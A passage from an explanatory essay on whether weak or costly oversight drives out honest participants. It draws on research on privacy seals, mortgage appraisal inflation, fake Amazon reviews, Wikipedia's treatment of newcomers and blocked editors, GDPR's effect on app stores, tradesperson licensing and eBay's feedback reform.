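Both organisations charged the sites they certified, up to $7,999 a year at TRUSTe and $7,000 at BBBOnLine, so both had a reason to approve them, and their funding doesn't explain the difference. Edelman thought the bureau's tradition of self-regulation made it less willing to give seals to applicants who hadn't earned them.

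BBBOnLine's better record rests on very few sites. At the general rate, about seven of its 287 members would have been untrustworthy, so a result of three could easily be luck. Its strictness also caused applications to pile up. The programme had issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed to new applicants. The bureau's less demanding "reliability" seal had about 50,000 members, who were somewhat less trustworthy than those with the privacy seal.

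### TRUSTe's reply

Edelman posted a first version of the study in 2006, and TRUSTe (2006) rejected its conclusion that September, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that all the successful ones had to change something first. It said SiteAdvisor might be useful for monitoring but was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. Edelman had named four sites as certified despite bad practices. TRUSTe replied that two had left the programme, a third had never been a member and was on the list by mistake, and the fourth would have to submit its software to a new certification scheme.

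In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman responded that the two departed sites had held seals for at least 8 and 13 months and their practices had been bad all along. One of them, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and one email address entered there received 485 emails a week.

Rejecting 12% of applicants improves TRUSTe's group of certified sites only if reviewers reject the less trustworthy ones, and the sites they accept may still be worse than sites that never applied. The mistaken listing could affect the result more, because Edelman found six nearly identical sister sites on the same list. But even if all seven were among the 50 bad sites, removing them would leave 43 bad sites out of 917, or 4.7%, still nearly twice the rate elsewhere.

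The objection to SiteAdvisor is harder to dismiss, because TRUSTe's privacy seal put no limit on how many emails a site sent or what its software did. A site could therefore fail SiteAdvisor's tests while keeping every promise that TRUSTe had certified. Edelman answered that ordinary visitors take a seal as a general sign of good conduct. That seems right, but it means he showed that TRUSTe's members were more likely to do things visitors dislike, not that they broke their privacy policies. He cites LaRose and Rifon (2002), who scored 200 sites by hand and found that certified sites' policies allowed more invasive data collection, so the pattern does not depend on SiteAdvisor alone. However, the size of the gap comes only from SiteAdvisor's data, and Edelman disclosed that he sat on its advisory board. His comparison also can't distinguish bad sites that sought the seal from sites that became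 careless once they had it.

Later events support at least the charge of lax checking. The FTC (2015) alleged that TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

### When cheating goes unpunished

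Unpunished cheating can force an honest seller to stop trading, whereas a useless seal misleads customers but doesn't have that effect by itself. Suppose an honest grocer sells a kilo of flour for 10, and supplying it costs 9. A rival with a doctored scale sells 900 grams as a kilo for 9.50, and supplying it costs 8.10. Customers don't notice the missing 100 grams and go to the shop that looks cheaper, where they pay about 10.56 a kilo. The honest grocer can match the price and lose half the profit on each kilo, or cheat with a similar scale.

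This kind of fraud is ancient. Santa Clara University's *How Trust Is Abused in Free Markets* points out that the Torah and the Talmud both condemn false weights. Weights and measures were signs of legitimacy that cheats learned to imitate. Akerlof pointed out that dishonesty does harm beyond the money buyers lose to cheats, because it also drives legitimate firms out of business. If the honest grocer closes, people who would have paid 10 for a full kilo can no longer get one, and fraud statistics won't include them.

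William Black, a former US bank regulator, calls this process a Gresham's dynamic. Gresham's law holds that bad money drives out good, because people who can pay with either light or full-weight coins spend the light ones and keep the others. Black argued that bad ethics drove out good in the same way among US property appraisers before the 2008 financial crisis, and that senior people at lenders deliberately caused this.

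An American mortgage lender usually bases its loan on the purchase price or the appraiser's valuation, whichever is lower. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $300,000 for a house, and the lender will lend 90%. If the appraiser values the house at $280,000, the loan shrinks from $270,000 to $252,000. If the buyer can't find another $18,000, the sale falls through and the loan officer, who typically chose the appraiser, loses the deal.

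In December 2000, appraisers started a petition to the head of the federal Appraisal Subcommittee, and 11,000 of them eventually signed it. They reported that lenders and estate agents withheld work from appraisers who refused to inflate values, and blacklisted honest ones in favour of "rubber stamp" appraisers. *Testimony of Dennis J. Black* (2010), which an appraiser (not William Black) submitted to the official inquiry into the crisis, reproduces the petition and adds cases from Florida. Students in Dennis Black's professional courses told him that clients had ordered them to ignore missing kitchens and damaged walls, and many had lost clients by refusing. He reviewed 15 appraisals from one failed bank and concluded that all of them broke professional standards.

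These appraisers held licences and had a detailed code of conduct, but Dennis Black blamed the inflated appraisals on weak enforcement, including underfunded state boards and courts reluctant to punish bad appraisers. Appraisers also judge a house by recent sales nearby, so one inflated sale helped to justify the next, even for an appraiser who was trying to be accurate.

Appraisers' complaints about their clients are not neutral evidence, but loan records support them. *Competition and Appraisal Inflation* (2018) examined home-purchase loans made between 2003 and 2006 by New Century, a large subprime lender. The appraisal exactly equalled the purchase price in 47% of cases and was lower in only 2%. Independent valuations would be unlikely to match the price so often. However, the 2% figure understates how often appraisals were low, because many deals with low appraisals collapsed before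 the paperwork reached the lender.

Appraisal inflation was modestly worse where loan officers had more appraisers to choose from, as would be expected if they were choosing compliant ones. A one-standard-deviation increase in competition was associated with a rise of 1.6 to 3.7 percentage points in the share of appraisals that exactly matched the price. The effect grew from 2003 to 2005 but was no longer statistically significant in 2006.

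Tzioumis (2017), however, found that appraisers who inflated values got no more work afterwards. *Competition and Appraisal Inflation* explains this result convincingly. Tzioumis measured how far valuations exceeded the price, but a loan officer only needs the valuation to reach the price and has no reason to reward a higher one. Neither study counts honest appraisers who left the profession. The evidence is better on who got the work, and if work shifted away from honest appraisers, borrowers could meet fewer of them even if every one kept a licence.

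### Bought reviews on Amazon

The most direct measurements of how cheating affects honest rivals come from Amazon, where some sellers buy five-star reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) studies the private Facebook groups in which sellers recruit reviewers. The reviewer buys the product, posts five stars and gets a refund through PayPal. Research assistants traced about 1,500 products promoted this way between October 2019 and June 2020.

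Once recruiting began, the number of new reviews roughly doubled, and average sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. Sellers often advertised more and cut prices at the same time, which could have explained the increase. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues studied a short period when Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Sellers who had bought reviews just before the deletions behaved like other sellers who bought reviews, but benefited less from them. The comparison showed that the reviews themselves raised sales.

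Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of these products' reviews, but only after an average of more than 100 days, while the average recruiting campaign lasted 23 days. By the time the reviews disappeared, sellers had usually made the extra sales.

Buying reviews was also cheaper for sellers of shoddy goods. Sellers give away a unit for each review they buy and recover the cost from the profit on extra sales. For example, two products might both sell for $25, with the worse one costing $15 to make and the better one $20. A seller needs 2.4 extra sales to pay for a review of the worse product and 8.1 for the better one.

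Good sellers might still have a reason to buy fake reviews, because a new product with no reviews struggles to find its first customers, and a good one would keep its high rating once real buyers had tried it. Some economic models therefore predict that better sellers will buy more fake reviews, as a kind of advertising. The Amazon data mostly contradict this. After the campaigns ended, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, particularly for younger products. The prediction is more accurate when the payment doesn't depend on praise. Li, Tadelis and Zhou (2020) found that better sellers on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace, were the ones who chose to offer rewards for reviews.

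*Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) uses the same 1,500 or so products, along with close competitors, to estimate what honest sellers lose. After removing reviews that were probably fake, it estimates that a genuine reviewer had a 41% chance of being fully satisfied with a cheating seller's product and a 64% chance with an honest seller's. Shoppers couldn't tell the two apart. In a survey that paid 401 people for accurate guesses, respondents put the chance of fake reviews at 42% on average for products that had them and 39% for products that didn't.

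The researchers then built a model of how shoppers respond to ratings and prices, and simulated the same market without fake reviews or the suspicion they cause. Compared with that market, cheats sold 25.4% more units and honest products sold 4.1% fewer. The typical cheat charged 23 cents more, while the typical honest seller charged 6 cents less to compete. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* reports that a later version of the study puts the changes in units sold at 27.2% more for cheats and 4.4% fewer for honest products.

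Fake reviews hurt honest sellers because shoppers believe them and because shoppers stop trusting any high ratings, including genuine ones. UCLA Anderson Review reports that this general mistrust does honest sellers more harm. A product with excellent reviews then has to compete on price with worse products.

These are simulated losses of sales, and the study did not measure whether any honest seller left. A seller with a healthy margin may tolerate a 4% loss that would put another out of business. Gandhi and colleagues also looked at honest sellers' incentive to buy reviews. Most cheats would recover the cost of a bought review within a few quarters, while only about half of honest products would do so within two years. Many honest sellers could therefore profit from cheating but don't, presumably out of conscience or a fear of getting caught, which weaker enforcement would remove.

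Amazon has mixed incentives to enforce its rules. The 2024 draft concluded that fake reviews slightly increased its revenue, but Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) concluded that they ultimately harm the platform. The draft's model also suggests that quietly deleting fakes is the costliest policy for Amazon in the short run, because Amazon loses the inflated sales while shoppers remain just as suspicious. New features can also make the problem worse. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* found that Amazon's AI-written review summaries gave fake reviews too much weight, and that sellers who manipulated reviews rose in the sales rankings relative to competitors after the summaries appeared.

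### Would less oversight help?

Removing a weak check would sometimes help. If sites with TRUSTe's seal really were worse than others, visitors would have been better off without the seal. But abolishing appraisal standards or ending Amazon's deletions would have made cheating safer and left honest rivals more exposed to it.

The worked example may overstate the benefit of repeal, because it assumed that exploiters charge the same price as everyone else. It put the share of exploiters at 29% with the rule and 20% without it. Suppose instead that, without the rule, exploiters use part of their gain from cheating to cut the price from 10 to 7, and honest participants have to match them. Honest participants now earn 7, so 56 of the 80 stay. Exploiters earn 12, so all 20 stay and make up 26% of the market. In this case, repeal lowers the exploiters' share from 29% to 26%, rather than to 20%.

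Regulators took the opposite approach in the appraisal market. A code of conduct introduced in 2009 put management companies between lenders and appraisers for many loans, so loan officers could no longer simply pick an obliging appraiser. Agarwal and colleagues (2014) found that the code reduced the upward bias in valuations by as much as 45%. Eriksen and colleagues (2016) still found bias when they compared pairs of appraisals of the same foreclosed homes, made between 2012 and 2015, in which only one appraiser knew the agreed price. The appraiser who knew it chose different comparison sales and arrived at that price. Wagner (2016), urging a committee of the US House of Representatives to keep the post-crisis reforms, therefore overstated their effect by testifying that they had stopped appraisal fraud and supported honest appraisers.

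Some in the industry have since called for making it easier to become an appraiser. *Competition and Appraisal Inflation* warns that this could inflate appraisals further, even if the newcomers were as able as existing appraisers, because more of them would be competing for clients who still prefer a high valuation.

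## Who leaves when mistakes and compliance costs rise?

The studies of appraisers and Amazon sellers measured lost work and lost sales, but none of them counted the honest participants who gave up. Departures are easier to see on Wikipedia, where every edit is public, and in Google's app store, where researchers can check each quarter which apps are still available. Well-meaning people may leave Wikipedia when a system for catching vandals rejects them too, and apps may disappear from the store when a new law makes compliance expensive.

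### Well-meaning newcomers on Wikipedia

Anyone can change a Wikipedia article, and the change usually appears at once. Other editors check it afterwards and can revert it, which restores the previous version. The number of active editors on the English edition, meaning registered people who made at least five edits a month, grew from hundreds in 2001 to 56,400 in March 2007 and then began to fall.

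During the years of growth, volunteers wrote software to fight vandalism. In 2006, vandals inserted references to a cartoon character called Squidward throughout the encyclopedia, and an administrator responded with a bot (a program that edits by itself) that recognised such edits by their wording. A later bot, ClueBot NG, used machine learning to remove more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, typically within five seconds. Other tools leave the decision to a person. Huggle, for example, shows its user suspected vandalism to approve or reject with a single click.

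Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, asked whether these defences were driving away people Wikipedia needed. Newcomers might have become worse, in which case more rejections would mean the system was working. To find out, the researchers and some volunteers took a random sample of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. They read what each newcomer had done in a first editing session, which ended when an hour passed without an edit. The software they used hid the dates, so nobody could judge later arrivals more harshly.

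The judges sorted newcomers into four classes: vandals who meant to harm or offend, people who did damage for fun, people who tried to help but weren't productive, and people who made valuable contributions. They often disagreed about the exact class, so the study counts everyone who tried to help as "desirable", however poor the result, and everyone else as undesirable. With only these two groups, 93.6% of individual ratings matched the group's.

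A newcomer counted as "surviving" if they edited again between two and six months after their first session. The six-month limit gives people who joined late in the study as much time to return as those who joined early.

The quality of newcomers fell before the decline began. The share who were desirable dropped from 92.2% in the first half of 2005 to 79.8% in the first half of 2006, then stayed roughly steady. Wikipedia's treatment of newcomers changed next. Between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of desirable newcomers who had at least one first-session edit reverted rose from 6.1% to 18.2%, while the share who survived fell from 25.6% to 11.7% and did not recover.

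These percentages come from small samples of about 80 desirable newcomers per half-year. Roughly 20 survived in the first period and 9 in the second. Chance alone would seldom produce such a drop, but the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 26 percentage points.

First-session reverts also can't explain most of the fall in survival. They affected an extra 12 in every 100 desirable newcomers. Even if all 12 left, and a quarter of them would have stayed without the revert, survival would have fallen by only about 3 points, compared with the 14 that the study recorded. Some of the rest may come from rejections that this measure leaves out, such as later reverts and the deletion of whole articles. Some may have nothing to do with rejection. By 2009, the articles newcomers worked on were four times as long as in 2004, so easy improvements were probably harder to find. In the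 study's statistical model, survival fell over the years even among newcomers with the same experience of rejection.

Halfaker and colleagues had the impression that most of the rejections arose because desirable newcomers misunderstood the community's norms, so not all of them were mistakes in the ordinary sense. An editor who removes an unsourced paragraph may be applying the rules correctly. But the removal still penalizes someone who was trying to follow them, and the newcomer may well experience it as an accusation of vandalism.

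### How much harm did the tools do?

Halfaker and colleagues estimated separately the effect of a revert by a bot or by someone using a tool such as Huggle. They expressed the result as a change in the odds that a newcomer would stay (a 20% chance of staying is odds of 1 to 4). Among all newcomers, the coefficient for a tool revert was −0.67, which roughly halves the odds, on top of the reduction from any revert. Among desirable newcomers, it was −2.16, which cuts the odds by almost nine-tenths.

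The second figure suggests that tools put desirable newcomers off, but it is too imprecise to establish that they put them off more than other newcomers, even though the central estimate shows a much larger effect. Its standard error is 1.09, so the 95% range runs from about −4.3 to just below zero. The figure for all newcomers, −0.67, lies well inside this range. If a desirable newcomer has a 20% chance of staying, the study estimates that an ordinary revert lowers that chance to about 13%. A revert by tool lowers it to about 2% on the central estimate, but the range allows anything from 0.2% to nearly 13%, which is almost the same as for an ordinary revert.

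The timing also suggests that the tools didn't cause the whole decline. They accounted for none of the reverts that desirable newcomers received in 2006 and 40% by 2010, but survival had already dropped by early 2007. Stricter human standards more likely caused the first fall. In 2006, Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, urged editors to care more about quality than quantity, and cases of libel had led editors to tighten the rules on articles about living people.

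Tools did change what happened after a rejection. By custom, a Wikipedia editor who disagrees with a revert raises it on the article's discussion page, and the person who made the revert replies. Halfaker and colleagues counted how often experienced editors replied to newcomers who did this. Editors who had reverted by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010, down from 67% in 2005. Users of Twinkle, a browser add-on that automates some of the work, replied 53% of the time on average, and users of Huggle only 7%. Another 918 newcomers tried to discuss a revert with a bot, and none of the major bots could reply. Twinkle makes rejection faster, as Huggle does, so speed alone does not prevent a conversation. Huggle's users, though, work through a continuous queue of suspect edits.

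### Did the vandals stay?

The study shows that desirable newcomers left at a higher rate than before, but it gives no survival rate for vandals, so it can't show whether the mix of remaining editors became worse. The desirable share, which held steady at about 80%, describes newcomers when they arrived. Many vandals probably never planned to stay for two months, and they may have left even faster than everyone else. Others may have returned under new names, which the study would count as new people.

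There is also some evidence that the tools served their main purpose. Earlier research cited by Halfaker and colleagues found that vandalism was visible for less and less time. Wikipedia could therefore have lost many honest contributors while its readers saw fewer false statements.

### The same decline on hundreds of smaller wikis

English Wikipedia is unusual, and its decline coincided with the rise of Facebook and smartphones, which gave people other things to do online. TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill repeated much of the analysis on Wikia, a host for wikis about subjects such as video games and popular culture, in *Revisiting “The Rise and Decline” in a Population of Peer Production Projects*. They studied the 1% of its wikis with the most registered contributors, or 769 wikis according to Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the ‘Rise and Decline’* (2018).

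The average wiki grew for three or four years and then declined. An outside event such as the growth of Facebook can't explain this pattern, because the wikis started in different years and declined at similar ages. Newcomers were less likely to keep editing if someone reverted their work in their first session. The effect was nearly the same size as on Wikipedia, where a revert roughly halved the odds that a newcomer stayed.

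The replication leaves the question about honest newcomers open, though. TeBlunthuis and colleagues didn't separate well-meaning newcomers from malicious ones, partly because many wikis covered subjects they didn't know or used languages they couldn't read. They noted that Halfaker and colleagues had found similar results for well-meaning newcomers and for newcomers as a whole, and that vandalism appeared to be rarer on Wikia. They also couldn't confirm the effect of tools, because bots reverted too few newcomers for a precise estimate. They warned readers against drawing causal conclusions.

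On these wikis, rejection rates rose during the first year, stayed level for most of a wiki's life and rose again in the fourth year, when the number of editors was already starting to fall. If rejection were the main cause of the decline, it would probably have risen first. Established editors may instead become stricter as a project needs less new material. Hill's team has since studied Wikipedia editions in other languages and sites about rock climbing, open-source software and other interests. University of Washington (2025) reports that successful sites tend to grow steeply for five to seven years and then gradually attract less new content. Because this pattern is common, it is harder to blame any one site's decline on its rules.

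### What a penalty does to established members

Newcomers have invested little in a community and lose almost nothing by leaving. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) followed people with more to lose, 6,026 Wikipedia editors who had been active for at least a month before their first temporary block, which stops someone from editing for a set period. The median block lasted one day. All the editors had broken conduct rules, for example by insulting someone or repeatedly undoing another editor's changes. The researchers excluded people whose first block was for vandalism or spam, because accounts opened only to cause trouble have no reason to reform.

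Within six months, 30% of these editors had stopped taking part in discussions, and a third of those who stopped did so during the block. The study tracks only discussions, so some may have kept editing articles. Editors with a previous block were more likely to leave than those without one, and the risk of leaving was highest in the month of the block.

The paper gives two figures for the share of blocked editors who broke the rules again within six months, 18% in its introduction and 38.5% in its results. The higher figure fits its other findings better. About 52% of the editors eventually received another block, half of them within 32 days, so around 26% must have reoffended in that time, which is already more than 18%.

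Editors who had been in the community longer and interacted with more people were less likely to leave during a block, but more likely to break the rules again soon afterwards. The penalty therefore tended to remove people with weak ties to the community and did little to change the behaviour of those with strong ties. Longer blocks were associated with more departures but no less reoffending, so heavier penalties seem to have driven editors out, as the exit model predicts, without deterring further violations.

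The perceived fairness of a block mattered more than its length. Editors who argued that their block was unfair were more likely to reoffend, and those who apologised were less likely to. Reoffending was also much rarer when a moderator shortened the block after an appeal. That may be because people respond well to being heard, but moderators presumably also shorten blocks for the editors who seem least likely to reoffend. The reductions weren't random, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

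### Can a welcome undo the damage?

Some of the loss might be avoidable if honest newcomers got help along with criticism. Halfaker and colleagues found that desirable newcomers who received a message from another editor in their first two months had about twice the odds of staying. But people who stay longer have more time to receive a message, so this doesn't prove that the messages made them stay.

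In 2012, the foundation behind Wikipedia supported a trial of the Teahouse, a page where experienced volunteers answer beginners' questions. *Tea & Sympathy*, by Morgan, Bouterse and colleagues, describes how beginners were chosen and invited. Each day a program listed people who had joined within the past 24 hours, had made at least ten edits and were not blocked. Volunteers looked through their edits and invited 40 to 60 of them. They invited people this soon because 60% of those who open an account never edit after their first day.

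Of the 7,339 invitations sent in the first three months, about 330 (4.5%) led to a visit. Visitors were probably keener to begin with than people who ignored the invitation, so comparing the two groups would reveal little about the invitation's effect. A later controlled experiment by Morgan and Halfaker instead compared newcomers who received an invitation with similar ones who didn't, whether or not they visited. Invited newcomers stayed at a higher rate. The scheme added a second, quicker judgement about which newcomers seemed worth keeping, and Wikipedia could still reject bad edits.

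### A privacy law and a million missing apps

Unlike Wikipedia's newcomers, who lost work they had already done, a developer facing a new law has to decide whether future income will cover the cost of complying. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, requires firms to have a lawful basis, such as consent, for using personal data. They must also keep the data secure and let people see, correct or delete it. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a firm's annual worldwide revenue, whichever is larger. The law covers any firm that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the firm is based.

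For *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. No complete catalogue existed, so they looked up every app they knew of, added the similar apps that Google suggested, and repeated this until the list stopped growing. They then checked every quarter which apps were still in the store.

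The store had 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and almost a million fewer a year later. About 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter before the law, and 600,000 disappeared in the quarter it took effect. The rate at which new apps arrived fell by 47%.

Most of the apps that left had hardly any users. Together they accounted for about 3.3% of usage, as estimated from the number of ratings each app received. They had also received less frequent updates than other apps. The exit model would predict this, since paying a lawyer isn't worthwhile for an app that earns almost nothing. Because these apps were so little used, counting departures greatly overstates what users lost.

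The apps that left were also more intrusive than the ones that stayed. Some apps ask for privacy-sensitive permissions, such as access to a phone's location, contacts or messages. Of the apps available just before the law took effect, 29.7% of those that asked for at least one such permission left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of those that asked for none. If half the apps asked for one beforehand, which is close to the average in the data, this difference alone would reduce their share to about 45%. By this measure, the law worked as intended, because it drove out a larger share of the apps it targeted.

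An intrusive app may still be honest, however. A map app needs its user's location, and a careful developer may withdraw an app because the law is hard to understand. In October 2019, Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers. About 85% described administrative burdens as a difficulty, and 36% said they didn't know enough about the law's details. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* (2022) notes that these figures may be too low because the survey missed developers who had already quit by 2019.

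### Were the remaining apps more private?

The evidence differs between two measures. Kollnig, Binns and colleagues (*Before and after GDPR*, 2021) downloaded about a million apps from the British version of the app store in 2017 and another million in 2020, while EU data law still applied there. Only 33.9% of the first set were still available when they collected the second. They searched each app's code for the web addresses of trackers, companies that combine data from many apps and websites to profile people.

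| Measure | Before the law | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New apps that ask for a sensitive permission | about 50% | about 44% | Janßen and colleagues |
| The same, weighted by usage | 57% | 47% | Janßen and colleagues |
| All available apps, weighted by usage | 75% | 71% | Janßen and colleagues |
| Apps with at least one tracker's address | 88.4% | 91.4% | Kollnig and colleagues |

The drop in permissions partly continued an earlier trend. After Janßen and colleagues allowed for that trend, the law was associated with a fall of about 2 percentage points among new apps instead of 6.5. Trackers became slightly more common, and the typical app contained trackers from five companies in both years. A tracker's address in an app's code doesn't prove that the app sends data there, and an app could have begun to ask for consent without removing any trackers. Still, two-thirds of the apps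 on sale in 2017 disappeared, and tracking did not visibly become less common.

### Did the law remove the apps, or did Google?

In *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022), Kollnig and Binns, of Oxford University, argued that Janßen and colleagues had largely measured the effects of Google's clean-up of its app store. Low-quality apps and copies of popular ones had piled up for a decade because the store charged developers only a one-time $25 fee and relied heavily on automatic checks. Google had begun removing apps without a privacy policy and had improved its software for detecting bad apps, and in December 2017 it announced stricter technical requirements.

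The dates give this explanation some support. The decline began in late March 2018, when the store lost 116,654 apps in one day. It lost about half a million more by the end of April. The number of apps then held steady for some weeks and started falling again six days before the law took effect. Thousands of developers acting independently would be unlikely to withdraw that many apps on the same day, two months before the deadline.

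Apple's store also had no comparable drop. Its number of apps barely changed between the first and second quarters of 2018, and it lost only about a tenth of them over the following quarters, much as it had before the law. Apple charged developers $99 every year and had always removed outdated apps, so it had no backlog to clear. If compliance costs had driven a third of apps out of Google's store, many developers should have left Apple's too.

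The critique also has a weakness, because the technical requirements of December 2017 don't explain why old apps vanished in spring 2018. The requirements covered new and updated apps and applied only from late 2018. Kollnig and Binns lacked Google's record of which apps it had removed and which their developers had withdrawn, and they concluded that nobody could separate Google's actions from the law's effects without that data.

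Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policies and thought they came too early or too late to explain the peak. They also looked for a group of apps that the law didn't affect. In the year after it took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared. For developers in Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan, the share ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Janßen and colleagues took these similar rates as a sign of the law's worldwide reach. But a worldwide clean-up by Google would produce the same numbers, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

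Joel Waldfogel, a co-author of the study, answered critics that month on a podcast, Technology Policy Institute's *Joel Waldfogel on Privacy and Innovation* (2022), shortly before Kollnig and Binns posted their paper. He accepts that Google's own cleanup accounted for some of the earlier departures, but says the departures matter little because so few people used the apps. He considers the fall in new apps the real loss. A later version of the study dates from 2023, and in January 2026 co-author Kesler's website still listed it as a working paper.

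The critique weakens the finding about new apps much less. The number of new apps in Apple's store also fell by about half by late 2018, and Google's clean-up could not have affected that store. The fall began before the law took effect, which could be because developers anticipated the law or because the market was filling up. The survey shows that the law deterred some launches, but it doesn't show that the law deterred half of them.

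Losing newcomers matters more than losing unused apps, because developers can rarely tell in advance which app will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 44% and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40%, nearly as much as the total number of new apps, so the decline was not limited to hopeless projects. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run users would lose about 32% of the value they get from apps as a result. The loss falls to 17.5% if developers can predict success slightly, as the data suggest. Both estimates assume that the law caused the whole fall in new apps, and neither counts any benefit from better privacy.

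The app store is therefore poor evidence that compliance costs leave a market with more exploiters. The clearest selection was against intrusive apps, and Google was responsible for an unknown part of that selection. The app store is better evidence that a costly rule can keep out newcomers with good products, who would not appear in a count of departures.

### Licences on a platform with reviews

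A licence imposes compliance costs before participants start work. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin, Larsen and Brynjolfsson, 2020) studied a large American platform where people hire tradespeople to work on their homes. Licensing rules for the same trade differ between states, which allowed a comparison of strict and lenient rules.

The researchers first asked whether customers cared about licences. The platform displayed a professional's licence only after verifying it, which took a varying amount of time, so they could compare how customers responded to the same professional before and after the licence appeared. The licence had little effect on whom customers hired, while prices and review ratings mattered a good deal. A separate survey of consumers suggested the same.

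Stricter licensing was associated with less competition for each job and higher prices, as Leland had feared. But customers didn't give better ratings where the rules were stricter, and they were no more likely to use the platform again. If the rules had mainly kept out bad tradespeople, satisfaction should have been higher. The rules probably kept out good and bad tradespeople in similar proportions, and customers paid more for about the same mix.

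States with strict rules may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and reviews are a limited test of quality. Customers can judge visible work such as painting, but may not learn for years that the wiring behind a wall is dangerous. Accidents caused by bad wiring are too rare to affect average ratings much, yet preventing them is one of the main reasons for licensing electricians.

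## When have tighter rules removed bad participants instead?

Customers on the home-repair platform chose tradespeople by their reviews and mostly ignored licences. Reviews only help if people write them honestly. Many buyers on the online marketplace eBay were afraid to do so, and eBay changed its rules in 2008 for that reason.

Buyers and sellers on eBay used to rate each other after a sale as positive, neutral or negative. A seller who expected a complaint could wait for the buyer's rating, then retaliate. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, found that sellers of electronics answered 37% of bad ratings with a bad rating, but only 0.04% of positive ones. Buyers had reason to avoid bad ratings, because many also sold on eBay and sellers could refuse to deal with a badly rated buyer.

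From May 2008, eBay sellers could give buyers a positive rating or none. Buyers could now complain without fear of a negative rating in return, so bad sellers were more likely to get bad records. The change added no paperwork or fees for honest sellers, but they could no longer use ratings to warn each other about bad buyers, and large sellers protested.

### Better behaviour or fewer bad sellers?

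Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, followed about 15,000 eBay users who were selling in May 2007, in categories ranging from laptops to model trains. They measured service with a separate set of ratings that eBay introduced that month and did not change in 2008. Buyers gave one to five stars for the description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. Sellers saw only averages, so buyers could already rate them without fear of retaliation, and a rise in these ratings after May 2008 should reflect better service.

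The average score rose by 0.06 from 4.71. Because nine in ten sellers scored between 4.35 and 4.90, this was enough to lift a seller from about the 40th percentile to the 60th. Sellers who had been below the median improved by 0.09, and the rest by 0.03.

Sellers did not leave any faster after the reform. About 1.2% had been leaving each month, and the reform changed this rate by a statistically insignificant 0.04 percentage points. The result was similar for low-rated and high-rated sellers. Klein and colleagues concluded that exploiters found it easier to behave better than to leave. In a sample of 470 complaints from before the reform, 43% mentioned poor communication, which is easy to fix. But 38% were about items that never arrived, and a seller who never meant to send the item would have to give up the fraud entirely to behave better.

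The finding on exit is also less precise than it sounds. Low-rated sellers had been leaving at 1.8% a month, and the margin of error includes an increase of about 0.6 percentage points, which would mean a third more departures.

Hui and colleagues had eBay's internal records of every electronics sale from July 2007 to July 2009. Negative ratings fell by half after the reform, low star ratings by 19% and formal disputes by 17%. Sellers who had retaliated also lost business. Before the reform, each retaliation was associated with 18 fewer sales over the next six months, allowing for the seller's previous size. After the reform, each was associated with more than 70 fewer. The average seller made only 30 sales in six months, so the losses must have been concentrated among large sellers.

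They then estimated how much of the improvement came from buyers moving to better sellers and how much from sellers behaving better. Their own example has two sellers:

| | Poor seller | Good seller | Bad sales in the whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% of sales, 10% of them bad | 60% of sales, 5% of them bad | 7.0% |
| After | 20% of sales, 10% of them bad | 80% of sales, 1% of them bad | 2.8% |
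| If only behaviour had changed | 40% of sales, 10% of them bad | 60% of sales, 1% of them bad | 4.6% |
| If only market shares had changed | 20% of sales, 10% of them bad | 80% of sales, 5% of them bad | 6.0% |

Bad sales fell by 4.2 points in total. Better behaviour alone would have cut them by 2.4 points, leaving 1.8 points, or 43% of the improvement, for the change in market shares. The change in market shares alone would have cut them by only 1 point, or 24%. Both percentages are valid, and they differ because the good seller's improvement reduces bad sales more when that seller has more customers.

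By this method, the shift away from bad sellers in the real data accounts for 75% to 77% of the fall in low star ratings, 60% to 70% of the fall in complaints and 49% to 60% of the fall in negative ratings. The study's headline range of 49% to 77% therefore reflects the choice of measure and the order of the calculation, not a statistical margin of error.

### How can both studies be right?

Most of the disagreement is about what counts as removing a bad seller. Suppose a marketplace has 90 honest sellers and 10 exploiters, each making 100 sales a month. Buyers learn to spot the exploiters, and half of the exploiters' sales move to honest sellers. Exploiters are still 10% of participants because nobody has left, but they now make only 5% of sales. Klein and colleagues' test of exit would find no change, while Hui and colleagues would find a large one. Buyers care more about the share of sales.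 The distinction matters on eBay because a trader who gives up the business may still come back to sell an old phone, and so never counts as having left.

Klein and colleagues checked for lost business by counting the star ratings that sellers received, and found no drop when the rule changed. But their figure averages up to a year of ratings, so a sudden loss of sales would show up only as a slow decline. The figure for low-rated sellers did start to decline slowly after the reform, but growth among high-rated sellers slowed by about as much, so the data don't show customers moving from one group to the other.

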